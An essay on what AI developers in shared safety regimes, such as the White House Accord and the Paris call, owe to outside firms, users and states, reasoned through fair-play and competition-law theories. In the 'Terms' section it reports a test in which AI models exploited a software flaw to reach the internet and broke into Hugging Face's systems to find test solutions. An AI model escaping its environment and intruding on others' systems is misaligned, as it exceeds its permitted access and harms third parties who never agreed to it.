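# What AI developers in shared safety regimes owe to outsiders

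## Shared AI safety regimes and the people outside them

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies signed a one-page agreement on how the companies would control their most capable AI models. The companies also promised to keep meeting to work out safety standards. Thinking Machines, a smaller AI developer, did not sign. If one of its models causes damage in 2027 and the victim sues, the judge will want to know what a careful developer does, and the most readily available answer may be whatever the six signatories have settled on by then. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a broadly favorable commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that courts could come to treat the agreement as legal custom and that smaller firms "lack a seat at the table" where the large ones draw it up.

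AI developers have entered several shared safety regimes, in which they test models together, agree on safety standards, or keep dangerous capabilities within a chosen group. They usually give public safety as the reason. These regimes also affect people who never joined. Members might owe these outsiders a vote, a hearing, compensation or a copy of the test results, or they might owe them nothing beyond what anyone owes a stranger.

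### Terms

In a shared safety regime, several AI developers follow common rules to test models, set safety standards, or limit access to models or the pace of development. The White House agreement is a limited example. A member is a firm or state that takes part in a regime and has a say in its rules or access to what it produces, as Google does in the White House agreement. An outsider is a firm, user or state that is not a member but is affected by the regime, as Thinking Machines might be.

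The same party can be a member of one regime and an outsider to another. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting in September without signing the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Six weeks later, Microsoft, nine other companies and six states signed the Paris call, published by the Prime Minister of Canada as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Google and Meta signed the White House accord but had not signed the Paris call when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* was published. The American and Chinese governments had not signed the Paris call by then either.

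An external cost is one that an activity imposes on people who neither take part in it nor agreed to it. Safety work can produce such costs. In July 2026, OpenAI internally tested the hacking ability of a released model and a stronger unreleased one, both set to refuse less than usual. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* recounts that the models exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, identified Hugging Face as a company that might host solutions to the test, and broke into its systems. Hugging Face, whose site distributes AI models and data, had not agreed to any of this. OpenAI ran the test alone, but a joint test under a shared safety regime could go wrong in the same way.

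Economists distinguish public goods, which everyone can use whether or not they pay, from club goods, which members can withhold from outsiders. The open repository promised by the Paris signatories would be a public good. It could hold testing tools and protocols for probing a model's weaknesses, and a student in Lima could use it as freely as a signatory. The threat reports that large developers share through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, are a club good. Often the knowledge is much the same, and members choose whether to publish or withhold it. Sometimes they have a decent reason to withhold it. A list of questions that trick a model into explaining a nerve agent would help a tester but also a poisoner, so the Paris signatories promised to publish only their "non-sensitive findings".

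### The White House Accord

The September agreement is titled the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump has told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". He signed the accord, as did the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chip maker Nvidia (Jensen Huang). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company, and Elon Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

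The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the operative text. Each company commits itself to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that track what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
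2. An internal team with the power to check that the controls work and to get faults repaired.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports of the team and the auditor and sees to it that the company acts on them.

The commitments are voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding", but the text contains no penalties and, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out, doesn't say who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. It also doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted. According to Deutscher's *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026), the six companies already had several of these practices in place. Considering the four layers alone, the accord places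 few demands on its signatories and none on anyone else.

Two other passages matter more to outsiders. In one, the companies undertake to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", and in the other, they accept that the steps may one day belong in laws or regulations. Together, these commitments could lead to six firms' practices becoming legal requirements for every developer. In a step in that direction, administration officials met the same six companies on 3 December 2026 to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them: an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and a first meeting of each board committee and "minimum internal standards" for the controls by 31 January 2027. The phrase leaves it unclear whether the six companies will share one set of minimum standards or each write their own. If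 they share one, smaller developers have good reason to care what it contains.

A regime that does too little can also harm outsiders. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the pact as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked over. If lawmakers hold off because the companies have promised to police themselves, and the companies do it badly, most of the harm will fall on people who signed nothing. In AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society made a similar complaint and called for legal liability and regulation instead, arguing that the American public bears the consequences of frontier developers' unsafe decisions.

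### Four things that members do together

The accord is mainly about standards. Regimes in general have four functions, and a regime may have one of them or all.

Joint testing of models is the easiest of these practices to support. Testers can find flaws before the public encounters them, and if the members publish their methods, a laboratory with ten employees can run tests that it could never have designed. The Paris signatories also want results that countries in different regions can compare and use. But a test can escape, as in the Hugging Face case, and, less visibly, joint testing can put outside developers at a commercial disadvantage. Once customers start to ask whether a model has passed the members' tests, a developer without access to those tests has no way to show that its model meets them, however safe it is.

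Common standards help outsiders by setting out how much safety work is enough, which small firms otherwise have to work out themselves and may get wrong. But compliance costs do not shrink with the size of the firm. A hypothetical $1 million audit would be negligible for Google but would take a tenth of the budget of a laboratory that spends $10 million a year. The four layers also require a company big enough to have an internal control team and independent directors. Small companies can still write standards. Deutscher mentions AIUC, a startup that released its own framework for AI safety audits, though with input from several prominent AI companies.

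Outsiders are worse off when they cannot read the standard. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on 9 September, asked the administration to release its unpublished voluntary federal framework for reviewing frontier models and to develop it in the open. A developer that cannot see the criteria for review cannot object to them or prepare for them.

Members can also limit access to a dangerous capability, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing with a model that is good at finding flaws in software. This could benefit outsiders greatly. If those with access repair a widely used program before criminals learn to attack it, everyone who runs that program is safer, including outsiders. But people without access bear the risk in the meantime. Their software stays unrepaired if nobody with access uses it, and competitors with access have a strong tool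 that they lack.

Slowing AI development is still mostly an aspiration. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies have asked the US government to support the tools needed to do it. A slower pace would give everyone more time to prepare and lower the odds of an accident that causes harm across borders. It would also delay the models' benefits, including any new drugs that sick people are waiting for. Rival laboratories could catch up if a limit applied only to the leaders, but a limit on the whole industry may keep the leaders ahead.

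### Who is outside

Smaller laboratories stand to lose money, customers and influence over rules they may later have to follow. They also lose certainty. The Cato Institute observes that the accord sets out what the major players should do but gives no such guidance to smaller or future firms. Future firms also cannot be invited to join, since they do not exist yet. Regimes need not exclude smaller companies, though. Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and other companies much smaller than Google signed the Paris call, which remains open to new endorsements.

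Users and developers of open-weight models have a different problem. The developer of such a model has published its trained parameters, so anyone can run or modify it and the developer cannot withdraw it. Under the first layer of the accord, a company monitors its models after release as well as in training. A developer can do this for a model on its own servers but can hardly do it for copies on other people's machines. If the law required such monitoring, publishing weights might become impractical even though nobody had decided to forbid it. A university that runs an open-weight model on its own computers to keep patient records in the building, for example, would keep the copy it has but might never get a better one.

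Other states could lose safety, access and influence over the standards. All six companies in the accord are American, and the standards they agree on will shape products that people use in Nairobi and Jakarta. Access is also fragile. The Cato Institute cites the export controls applied to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as a tool that can amount to a market ban. There is little sign that Washington wants to share control. The United States and China agreed in September on a channel for AI incidents, but *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Trump on the prospect of working with China: "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" Unlike a small laboratory, states can legislate. A country with a large market can set conditions on the products sold there, though a small or poor country will find that harder.

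The members' customers are a fourth affected group. They have no vote on the rules, and they may face higher prices, later releases and more refusals in exchange for safer products. They have contracts and can normally switch suppliers, but switching protects them less when the main suppliers have all agreed to the same terms.

### Law, fairness and prudence

Arguments about outsiders often conflate what the law requires, what fairness requires, and what would be prudent or generous. An example helps separate them. The members of a regime have built a good test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. A small laboratory that is not a member and did not pay for the test asks for a copy.

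The accord gives nobody a legal claim, including the laboratory. Ordinary law still applies. The Cato Institute suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could punish companies that break their public promises, and Duball reports a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. But remedies for deception or intrusion would not entitle the laboratory to take part in a regime or receive its tests.

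Whether fairness requires the members to hand over the test is a separate question from whether the law does, since people can wrong one another in ways that courts won't remedy. Trump's phrase "morally binding" does not help much here. A moral obligation is owed to somebody, and it is unclear from the phrase whether the other signatories, the public, or the laboratory that wants the test could complain if a signatory ignored it. The companies did write that their controls are critical to "a safe future for everyone", which gives us at least some reason to ask how everyone fares under them.

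The members might share the test out of prudence, because a disaster at the small laboratory would hurt them too or bring harsh regulation on the whole industry. They might also share it out of generosity. Sharing for either reason would be welcome, but it would not show that they owed it. A prudent member stops sharing once the laboratory no longer poses a danger, and a generous one may stop when it likes. If the members owe the laboratory the test, they need a justification for stopping, and the laboratory has a grievance if they have none.

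The deepest disagreement is about fairness, and there are five main positions. The first is that duties of fairness hold only among people who share in a cooperative scheme, so members owe outsiders no more than they owe any stranger. The second is that anyone who harms people without their agreement must answer for that harm, whether or not the victims joined anything. The third, from standards law, emphasizes procedure and holds that those who write rules for others owe them notice, a hearing and reasons. The fourth, from competition law, is more hostile to shared regimes and holds that rival firms should not settle safety terms among themselves at all. The fifth, from international justice, is that other states, which share the risks of frontier AI, are also owed a share in the regime.

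## The view that fairness binds only those who share in the scheme

The small laboratory that wants a copy of the members' nerve-agent test did nothing to produce it. The members paid for the test and gave up staff time to build it. On the first of the five positions, this settles the question of fairness, because special duties come from shared burdens. The philosophers who developed this idea were mostly asking why citizens should obey the law, and their examples are armies, wells and clean air. But the idea carries over fairly easily to a testing consortium, because its members also accept limits so that all of them gain.

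### What people who share burdens owe one another

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the principle of fair play in 1955 (quoted in Simmons 1979, *The Principle of Fair Play*). Under this principle, when people run a joint enterprise by rules that restrict their liberty, those who have obeyed the rules have a right to similar obedience from those who have benefited. Hart called this "mutuality of restrictions". The duty doesn't depend on a promise, and it is owed to the people who obeyed the rules, not to the public at large.

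The American philosopher John Rawls refined the principle in 1964. In the passage that Simmons reproduces, a person has a duty of fair play when six things are true:

1. A scheme of cooperation exists that benefits everyone who takes part.
2. The scheme is just.
3. It yields its advantages only if everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperates.
4. Cooperating costs each person something, or at least restricts their liberty.
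5. The benefits are free up to a point, so that someone who knows the others will cooperate can share the gain without doing so.
6. The person has accepted the benefits.

Such a person must do their part and may not free-ride on the efforts of the rest. Simmons thinks the list is too long. A town might ban watering lawns in the evening to keep up the water pressure, although the pressure would hold if half the households ignored the ban. The scheme doesn't need nearly everyone to comply, yet a resident who waters his lawn while his neighbors' grass turns brown still treats them unfairly.

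All of this concerns what a beneficiary owes to contributors. The case for excluding outsiders applies the same reasoning to what contributors owe to those who did not contribute. In *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, the political theorist Klosko (1987) gives the example of four people who dig a well together. They may refuse water to a fifth who did not dig, especially if they asked him to help and he declined. He would be entitled to the water only if he had shared in the work. The members of a testing consortium can say the same to the small laboratory. They will claim that it is no worse off than if they had never built the test. And if latecomers could demand the finished test for free, few firms would want to go first.

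This is a respectable argument, but it doesn't license members to treat outsiders as they please, because even strangers have claims on them. Members may not lie about an outside laboratory's products or break into its servers, and if their testers happen to learn that its chatbot is giving out recipes for poison, members should tell the laboratory.

The argument also protects fewer members than it seems to. Under Hart's formula, a party has a claim only if it has borne the burdens, and signing up is not enough. Suppose a small laboratory that never joined holds back a model for three months because the members' published protocol calls for more tests, and the members gain from the calmer market. Because the laboratory has submitted to the rules and the members have benefited, Hart's reasoning gives it a claim on them to hold back their own models when the protocol requires it. Outsiders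 who contributed nothing have no such claim, but some outsiders will have contributed quite a lot.

### Do outsiders owe the members?

Members can also use the principle to make claims against outsiders. If safer AI benefits everyone, outsiders who contribute nothing look like free riders, and perhaps they owe the members money or compliance.

In an invented example, three laboratories pay $10 million each for joint testing. The tests catch some bad failures, customers grow more confident in AI products, and each of the three gains $14 million. A fourth laboratory, which paid nothing and asked for nothing, gains $6 million from the same rise in confidence. The three then bill it $10 million.

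Hart's wording gives the bill some support, since the fourth laboratory has benefited from the others' submission to rules. The bill fails on Rawls's conditions because the fourth laboratory never accepted the benefit and the testing worked well enough without that laboratory.

Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, rejected all bills of this kind. In an example from 1974 that Simmons quotes, your neighbors find a public address system and start a program of entertainment. You and the 364 other adults in the neighborhood are each assigned one day a year to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. Now and then you have opened your window and enjoyed it. Your turn comes after 138 days. Nozick says you needn't take it, because you might well prefer to have neither the entertainment nor the day's work. At the very least, he adds, the benefit to you should exceed the cost of your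 share. The bill fails that test because it would charge the fourth laboratory $10 million for a benefit of $6 million. Even an equal four-way split of the $30 million would cost the laboratory $7.5 million, leaving it $1.5 million worse off than if nobody had tested anything. But a smaller bill would not satisfy Nozick either. He thinks a group can't push benefits on people and then demand payment, any more than it could throw books into their houses and charge for them, so in his view the laboratory owes nothing unless it consented.

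Simmons answers the arithmetic by arguing that doing your part need not mean doing an equal part, and that someone who benefits less can owe less. The four laboratories gain $48 million in total, and the fourth gets an eighth of that, or $6 million. If it paid an eighth of the cost, $3.75 million, it would still be $2.25 million ahead.

He would still excuse it, though, because it has received the benefit without accepting it. He illustrates the difference with a mad doctor who kidnaps you and injects you with a drug that makes you stronger and cleverer. You have benefited, but nobody would say you had accepted anything. To accept a benefit, you must either try to get it and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly. If you can't easily avoid the benefit, as with clean streets, taking it knowingly means understanding that other people's cooperation produced it. Taking it willingly means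 thinking it worth what it requires of you and not regarding it as forced on you. Most people who enjoy clean streets have never formed such a view.

Benefits that people must seek out are different. Simmons's example is Jones, who angrily refuses to help with a neighborhood well and then sneaks out every night to take water from it. Jones never consented to the scheme, but he plainly owes his neighbors a share of the work. The fourth laboratory would be in his position if it quietly used the members' test suite to check its own models. It owes nothing for the general rise in customer confidence, which it received without seeking.

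Many people will still feel that the laboratory is taking unfair advantage of the scheme. Simmons recognizes this kind of feeling but thinks it is mistaken. His example is Willie, a tenant who likes his tidy neighborhood but would rather live in an ugly one than spend his weekends gardening. The neighbors call him a free rider. Yet Sam, a salesman who works in the neighborhood all week, enjoys the tidy yards just as much, and it would be absurd to expect him to help maintain them. Willie has done no more than Sam to join the scheme, so on Simmons's view fairness doesn't require him to help either.

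### Benefits that nobody can do without

Klosko noticed that Nozick's examples all concern things of little value, like a neat hedge, and he thinks this is the main reason it's easy to side with people like Willie. He asks us to imagine a small territory whose neighbors have announced plans to massacre the inhabitants. The inhabitants organize a common defense with compulsory military service, but one man would rather carry on as usual. Although the man never asked for protection and can't avoid receiving it, Klosko finds it obvious that he should serve.

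On this account, people can owe a contribution for a benefit that they never accepted if three conditions hold:

1. The benefit is worth the effort of providing it.
2. It is indispensable to an acceptable life, so that we can presume that everyone wants it, as with physical security or protection from a hostile environment.
3. The scheme distributes its benefits and burdens fairly.

The fourth laboratory's $6 million clearly fails the second condition, because nobody needs extra revenue in the way that people need protection from a massacre. Whether the benefit is worth its cost is less straightforward. In 1987, Klosko weighed benefits and burdens for the community as a whole. If all four laboratories paid $10 million, they would spend $40 million to gain $48 million, which is hardly the obvious surplus he requires. His later work also considers the individual, and by that standard demanding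 $10 million in return for $6 million is unfair. So the laboratory owes nothing even on Klosko's theory, the one most favorable to the members.

The members have a stronger case if they appeal to a different benefit. Suppose their joint tests kept a model off the market that would have helped someone engineer a deadly virus. Everyone in the country, including the fourth laboratory's staff, has now received something indispensable. That laboratory begins to resemble a driver in another of Klosko's examples, who refuses to modify his car while everyone else pays to clean up dangerously polluted air. If it releases its own models untested, the three members have a legitimate complaint.

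The members would have to show that joint testing prevents disasters, which is much harder than showing that it reassures customers. The size of the disaster can't make up for a remote chance of averting it. Klosko thinks that the commander at the Alamo, facing near-certain defeat, was right to let his men leave if they wished: "Hopeless causes require volunteers." The members would also have to share the burden fairly, and a flat fee might not be fair when laboratories differ so much in size. Klosko allows unequal burdens only if there are good grounds for the differences.

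The comparison with dirty air is also imperfect. One more unmodified car makes no measurable difference to the air, so we need the idea of fair play to explain what its driver does wrong. An untested model, however, might do great damage by itself. If so, the main objection to the fourth laboratory is that it endangers people. Anyone in danger could make that objection, whether or not they had paid for any testing, and they could also make it against a careless member of the scheme.

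Klosko also allows a scheme to add lesser projects once it has a just claim on people because it provides something indispensable. An unwilling contributor must then show that the whole package has become unfair or no longer worth having. A scheme that provides only conveniences can't oblige anyone to join in. So a regime that actually prevented engineered pandemics could perhaps expect outsiders to follow its reporting format as well, but a regime that had produced only a reporting format could not.

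### Paying a share or following the rules

Suppose the fourth laboratory feels guilty and wires the members $3.75 million. According to Tosi's *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play* (2018), the laboratory would be misunderstanding the duty. Fair play requires people to follow the rules of the scheme from which they benefit, not to even out benefits and burdens in general. If it required the latter, you would owe money to every street musician whose playing you stopped to enjoy. Tosi illustrates the duty with a railway that sells tickets on the platform but has no barriers. A passenger who boards without a ticket takes a freedom that the others have given up, and to play fair with them he must buy a ticket.

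For Tosi, a person has a duty of fair play when a scheme is reasonably just and fair, its rules define each person's part, the cooperators bear burdens to produce a real benefit, and the person has voluntarily accepted that benefit. The rules work like the terms of a contract. Someone who has agreed to paint your house can't discharge the obligation by mowing your lawn, even if the two jobs are worth the same. Likewise, if the consortium's rule is that every developer must run the common tests before a release, any duty the fourth laboratory has is to run those tests, and it can't discharge that duty by paying money instead.

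Tosi argues that latecomers who take water from a well violate no duty of fair play if the scheme has no rule under which they could join, though they may have infringed the diggers' property rights and owe compensation for that. He therefore disagrees with Simmons about Jones. On this view, if the three laboratories' rules cover only the three, they can't accuse the fourth of breaking them. Members can call outsiders free riders only if they have first given them a way to join.

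If they do, and they invite any developer that benefits to join for $3.75 million and run the common tests, the fourth laboratory's position is harder to defend. Acceptance, as Tosi understands it, is a state of mind and needn't show in behavior. If the laboratory knows the rules, is glad of the $6 million and gains more than following the rules would cost, it owes the members its compliance. After paying $3.75 million to join, it would come out ahead only if the extra cost of running the tests were below $2.25 million.

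Jiafeng Zhu and Brookes Brown would give the laboratory more freedom. They accept that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme should make a fair return, but think that those people may choose what form it takes. They discuss a runner who won't help his neighbors clean the paths he runs on but bakes them cakes every week instead. The fourth laboratory might likewise publish its own tool for finding dangerous flaws in models. Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, agrees that such substitutes can be acceptable when people could live without the benefit, but not when it is indispensable. A woman called up for two years of military service, for example, can't make documentaries about the army instead. People tend to overrate their own contributions, and if everyone chose their own, the country's defense might collapse. Each of the four laboratories might also overrate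 its own contribution, such as its blog posts, and conclude that it had done enough.

But Klosko also wants people who disagree about who should contribute what to settle it democratically, with one vote each. In one example, Clara's neighbors trim the trees on their street and then tell her to repay them by painting the firehouse red. Even if the trimming benefits her more than the painting would burden her, the demand can be unfair, because the neighbors chose the task to suit themselves and gave Clara no say. Klosko is writing about citizens and their governments, and one can argue over who should have a vote in a consortium, but it can hardly be only the three laboratories demanding the contribution. If they insist that the fourth follow their rules, rather than do something useful of its own choosing, they should let it help write those rules.

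### When the scheme is unfair to outsiders

Rawls's requirement that the scheme be just looks like a promising way for outsiders to make claims of their own. Suppose the three laboratories set a high entrance fee because they know the fourth can't pay it, and then persuade large customers to buy only from developers that have passed the common tests. If an unjust scheme creates no duties of fair play, the fourth laboratory does nothing wrong by ignoring the rules.

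Much depends on what counts as injustice in the scheme. Tosi requires that the scheme respect the duties of justice we owe to everybody and distribute its benefits and burdens fairly among its own members. In his comparison with a high school basketball game, it doesn't matter to fair play that one team comes from a poor district and arrived on an uncomfortable bus, but it would matter if that team had to shoot at a smaller rim. By that standard, the fourth laboratory has no fair-play complaint merely because it has less money than Google, but it would have one if the members made newcomers pass a harder test than they had set themselves. Tosi reports that most defenders of fair play also tolerate some unfairness, so one or two clumsy rules would not free anyone from the scheme.

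Simmons doubts that the whole scheme needs to be just for its members to have obligations to one another. He thinks there can be fair play even among thieves, because each has relied on the others. If the objection to an unjust scheme is that it makes people carry full burdens for less than a fair share of the benefits, then it should be enough that the person being asked to contribute gets a fair share. It would follow that a well-treated member still owes the other members its part, even while the regime treats outsiders badly. The mistreatment is a reason to oppose the regime, and sometimes an overriding one, but it doesn't cancel what the members owe one another.

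Either way, the justice requirement can cancel a duty that outsiders would otherwise have had to the members, but it can't create a duty that the members have to outsiders. If a railway's fares are outrageous, I may have no duty to support it, but that doesn't entitle me to a seat on the train. To show that the members owe the fourth laboratory access, or compensation for its lost customers, we need some other principle, such as one about harm.

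The requirement does give members a reason to behave well if they want something from outsiders. The signatories of the White House accord ask nothing of other developers yet, but if they came to expect everyone to follow their minimum standards, they would have to treat other developers fairly in return.

### Fair play or a natural duty

Several philosophers think that Klosko's examples have little to do with fair play. *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice* (Klosko 2020) responds to three of them, Simmons, John Horton and Leslie Green. In their view, what matters about national defense or clean air is that people badly need it. If a basic need can be met only by cooperation, it's wrong not to cooperate, regardless of who has already contributed. Green and Horton think that people do have this duty, while Simmons thinks only that Klosko's argument depends on it. It would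 be a natural duty of justice, which everyone owes to everyone, whether or not they have promised or received anything. Rawls himself came to think, in *A Theory of Justice*, that too few citizens voluntarily accept the state's benefits for fair play to bind them all. He relied instead on a natural duty to support just institutions that apply to us and, where this takes little sacrifice, to help create ones that don't yet exist.

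This dispute matters greatly to outsiders. If duties come from shared burdens, a country that has contributed nothing to AI testing has no special claim on those who have, but if duties come from need, the danger to its people may be enough to give it a claim.

Klosko replies that his critics have left out reciprocity. Community C's defense efforts protect Anne. Ben lives outside the protected area, and Carl lives in another country, which has its own defenses. If none of the three contributes to C's defense, C's members have a much better complaint against Anne than against Ben or Carl. A duty to provide for people's needs can't explain the difference, since C's members need defense just as much whichever of the three we ask to contribute.

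Klosko finds two further problems with natural duties. The first is that they don't settle whom we must help. A duty to protect human rights, such as the philosopher Allen Buchanan proposes, doesn't explain why someone in El Paso should support institutions that protect people in distant Bangor, Maine, rather than people just across the border in Ciudad Juárez, whose need may be greater. The second is how much sacrifice they can require. Most of us think you must pull a drowning man from a swimming pool even if it ruins your shoes, but few think you must run into a burning building that may collapse on you. Natural duties to help are usually limited in this way, yet states ask for heavy taxes and sometimes for soldiers' lives. Klosko argues that fair play can justify heavy burdens because those who bear them have received equally weighty benefits from others who bear them too. He thinks that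 when Rawls confines his natural duty to the institutions that "apply to us", Rawls is relying on reciprocity without calling it that.

This is a good answer to the question that Klosko is asking, which is why people should make large sacrifices for a particular scheme.

Klosko's argument is less useful against the modest requests that outsiders are likely to make. A small laboratory might ask for a copy of a finished test. Copying a file takes almost no effort, so even a duty limited to small sacrifices could require it. Klosko accepts a duty of easy rescue for the sake of argument, and says that he isn't trying to refute natural duty theories in general. His objections would defeat a demand that the members spend another $30 million on outsiders' behalf, but not a demand for a simple warning or a copy of the test. The exceptions would be a test that gave away a valuable commercial advantage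 or one that helped a poisoner, as a nerve-agent test might.

In *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, the legal philosopher Waldron (1993) defends natural duties while still distinguishing insiders from outsiders. When an institution does justice among a limited group, people inside the group must accept its decisions, but outsiders must only refrain from sabotaging it. In 1985, French agents blew up a Greenpeace ship in a New Zealand harbor, and French officials then obstructed the investigation. The officials had promised New Zealand's courts nothing and had probably never benefited from them, so neither consent nor fair play explains why the obstruction was wrong. Waldron argues that it was wrong because everyone has a duty not to undermine just institutions anywhere. If a testing regime were just, the fourth laboratory needn't take the members' tests under this view, but it shouldn't leak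 the questions or bribe the evaluators.

Waldron has states in mind, and a group of companies doesn't automatically have the same standing. He also requires that an institution be effective and that there be good reason to recognize it rather than a rival. It isn't obvious whether a developer in Nairobi should support the White House accord or the Paris call.

Waldron also thinks that an institution needs a justification for limiting its concern to its own group. A father called Hobbes divides a cake equally among his five children, and Calvin, the boy next door, leans over the fence and asks for an equal slice. Hobbes may be right to refuse, for instance because he knows that Calvin's family has already served cake. But Waldron allows that outsiders may sometimes justly demand to be treated as insiders. His example is someone from Bangladesh whose claims are left out of rich countries' schemes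 of distribution. A laboratory that can afford its own chemists is in much the same position as Calvin when his family has already served cake. If a laboratory can't afford them, the members need a better reason for refusing it than that they paid for what they have.

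## The view that members must answer for the costs they impose

A laboratory that asks for a copy of the members' test wants a share in something that others made. Many outsiders would settle for the regime no longer costing them money. In an invented example, several large developers agree not to sell any model until it passes their common tests, and big customers start asking every supplier for the results. A small laboratory outside the agreement spends $1 million on compliance and loses $2 million in sales because the tests delay its next model. It also gains $1.3 million, partly because the members publish their tests and partly because there are fewer incidents to frighten customers away. The laboratory is $1.7 million worse off than if the regime had never existed.

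On the second of the five positions, the members must answer for that loss even though the laboratory contributed nothing to their scheme. People more often use this kind of argument against careless developers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that companies will probably spend too little on preventing harm from their AI systems, because the harm often falls on third parties. A biased tool for assessing defendants before trial, for example, is more likely to hurt the defendants than its buyer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that one developer's carelessness "could devastate the entire industry", with its competitors bearing most of the losses.

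The members can therefore reply that the small laboratory was endangering them. This is a good reply to part of the complaint, because if the common tests are no more than any careful developer should run, the laboratory was never entitled to save the $1 million. The reply is weaker against the complaint about lost sales, because a developer can have a duty to the public to make its model safe without having a duty to its rivals to release it late.

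### Why losing customers is normally no wrong

Businesses routinely take sales from one another without wronging anyone. Cornell (2020), in *Competition Wrongs*, quotes two philosophers on why. Arthur Ripstein says that if you build a better mousetrap, I may lose customers, but you haven't interfered with anything that was mine to control. Ronald Dworkin compares us to swimmers in separate lanes, where the winner deprives the others of the blue ribbon without entering their lanes. Both think that a loss is a wrong only when somebody violates a right, and nobody has a right to customers. If so, the laboratory's complaint about its sales fails.

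Cornell, a legal scholar, agrees about the mousetrap but explains it differently. He borrows Thomas Nagel's observation that boxers should each try to win without the slightest consideration for the other, because the match would have no point otherwise. Market rivals have a similar license, because we all get better mousetraps if their makers don't worry about ruining one another. But the license covers only conduct that serves the purpose for which we want competition. Someone who competes in a way that defeats this purpose must answer for the losses this causes others, even if they had no right to what they lost.

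One of his examples is a juice that Coca-Cola sold with the words "pomegranate blueberry" in large letters on the label. It was 99.4 percent apple and grape juice and contained 0.3 percent pomegranate. POM Wonderful, which sells actual pomegranate juice, sued, and the US Supreme Court let the case go ahead. The label misled shoppers, not POM, and POM had no right to the shoppers' money, but it lost sales because of the label and had a grievance of its own.

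Defenders of rights can reply that POM must have had some right that we haven't yet identified. Cornell tries several and finds each either too strong or too weak. If POM owned its customers, it could object to a rival that won them with real pomegranate juice, which is absurd. If it only had a right that everyone obey the rules of the market, an unrelated fast-food chain would have the same complaint about the label. He also considers Hart's principle of fair play, under which Coca-Cola's offense would be enjoying the benefits of an honest market without being honest. The natural remedy would then be for Coca-Cola to hand over its gains. But POM's complaint is about what it lost, and it would be just as serious if Coca-Cola had hardly profited.

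Cornell would limit claims by asking what the conduct actually caused and what a court can practically handle. Without these limits, his account might seem to let in too many people, such as POM's dry cleaner or the small laboratory's landlord, who might also lose business. Some cases remain unclear even with the limits, but a laboratory that loses its own sales is not one of them.

### A rule that rivals make together

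In the invented example, the members agreed on a rule, and the laboratory's customers then held the laboratory to it. The members did not win those customers with a better model. On Cornell's account, this matters because firms may ignore a rival's losses only because competition has public value. When firms settle something together instead of competing over it, that justification no longer covers the effects of what they settled.

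The members may have done nothing wrong, but they need a different justification, and safety may be a very good one. In a 1941 case that Cornell quotes at length, Justice Traynor of California's Supreme Court wrote that people who persuade others to break a contract are justified if they are protecting something of greater social value than the stability of the contract, such as health or safety, but not if they merely want to get ahead of a competitor. By that standard, the members wronged the laboratory if they adopted the tests to keep small rivals busy, but not if they did so to keep nerve-agent recipes away from poisoners, though the laboratory's lost sales would still be regrettable.

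Real cases are often harder to sort. In 2010, Apple helped five of the six largest book publishers act together against Amazon, which controlled 90 percent of the e-book market and sold popular titles for $9.99. Over the following year, e-book prices rose by an average of 23.9 percent. An appeals court ruled against Apple by two votes to one. The dissenting judge thought Apple had opened up a market that Amazon was trying to close. Cornell doesn't say who was right, but he points out that both views depend on whether acting together was good or bad for the market as a whole. Neither depends on Amazon having a right to its position, or to wholesale terms that any single publisher was free to refuse.

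A safety regime that is justified overall can also contain a part that isn't. Suppose the members receive each new version of the tests three months before they publish it and use the time to prepare, while the small laboratory can't start until publication day. Of the $2 million the laboratory loses through delay, $1.2 million comes from this head start, which makes nobody safer. The public has good reason to want the tests but no reason to want the head start, so on this account the members have wronged the laboratory by causing $1.2 million of its loss.

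### Those who profit from a wrong

The developers who arranged the head start can't meet their obligations just by handing over whatever they gained from it. Goodin and Barry, in *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*, begin from the ordinary view that wrongdoers must fully compensate their victims, even if that takes far more than they gained from the wrong. But a regime also benefits developers who had no part in arranging the head start, such as one that joins a year later and receives early copies of the tests.

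The principle of fair play mainly protects insiders, and traditional accounts of it largely neglect illicit cooperation. Meketa (2015), in *Honor Among (the Beneficiaries of) Thieves*, considers illicit schemes that harm outsiders and concludes that those who willingly benefit acquire a fair-play obligation to recognize and respond to their culpability. If the late joiner knows about the head start and is glad of it, it can't disregard the small laboratory's losses. How much it should pay is less clear. A member could respond by paying the laboratory, or by voting to publish the tests to everyone on the same day.

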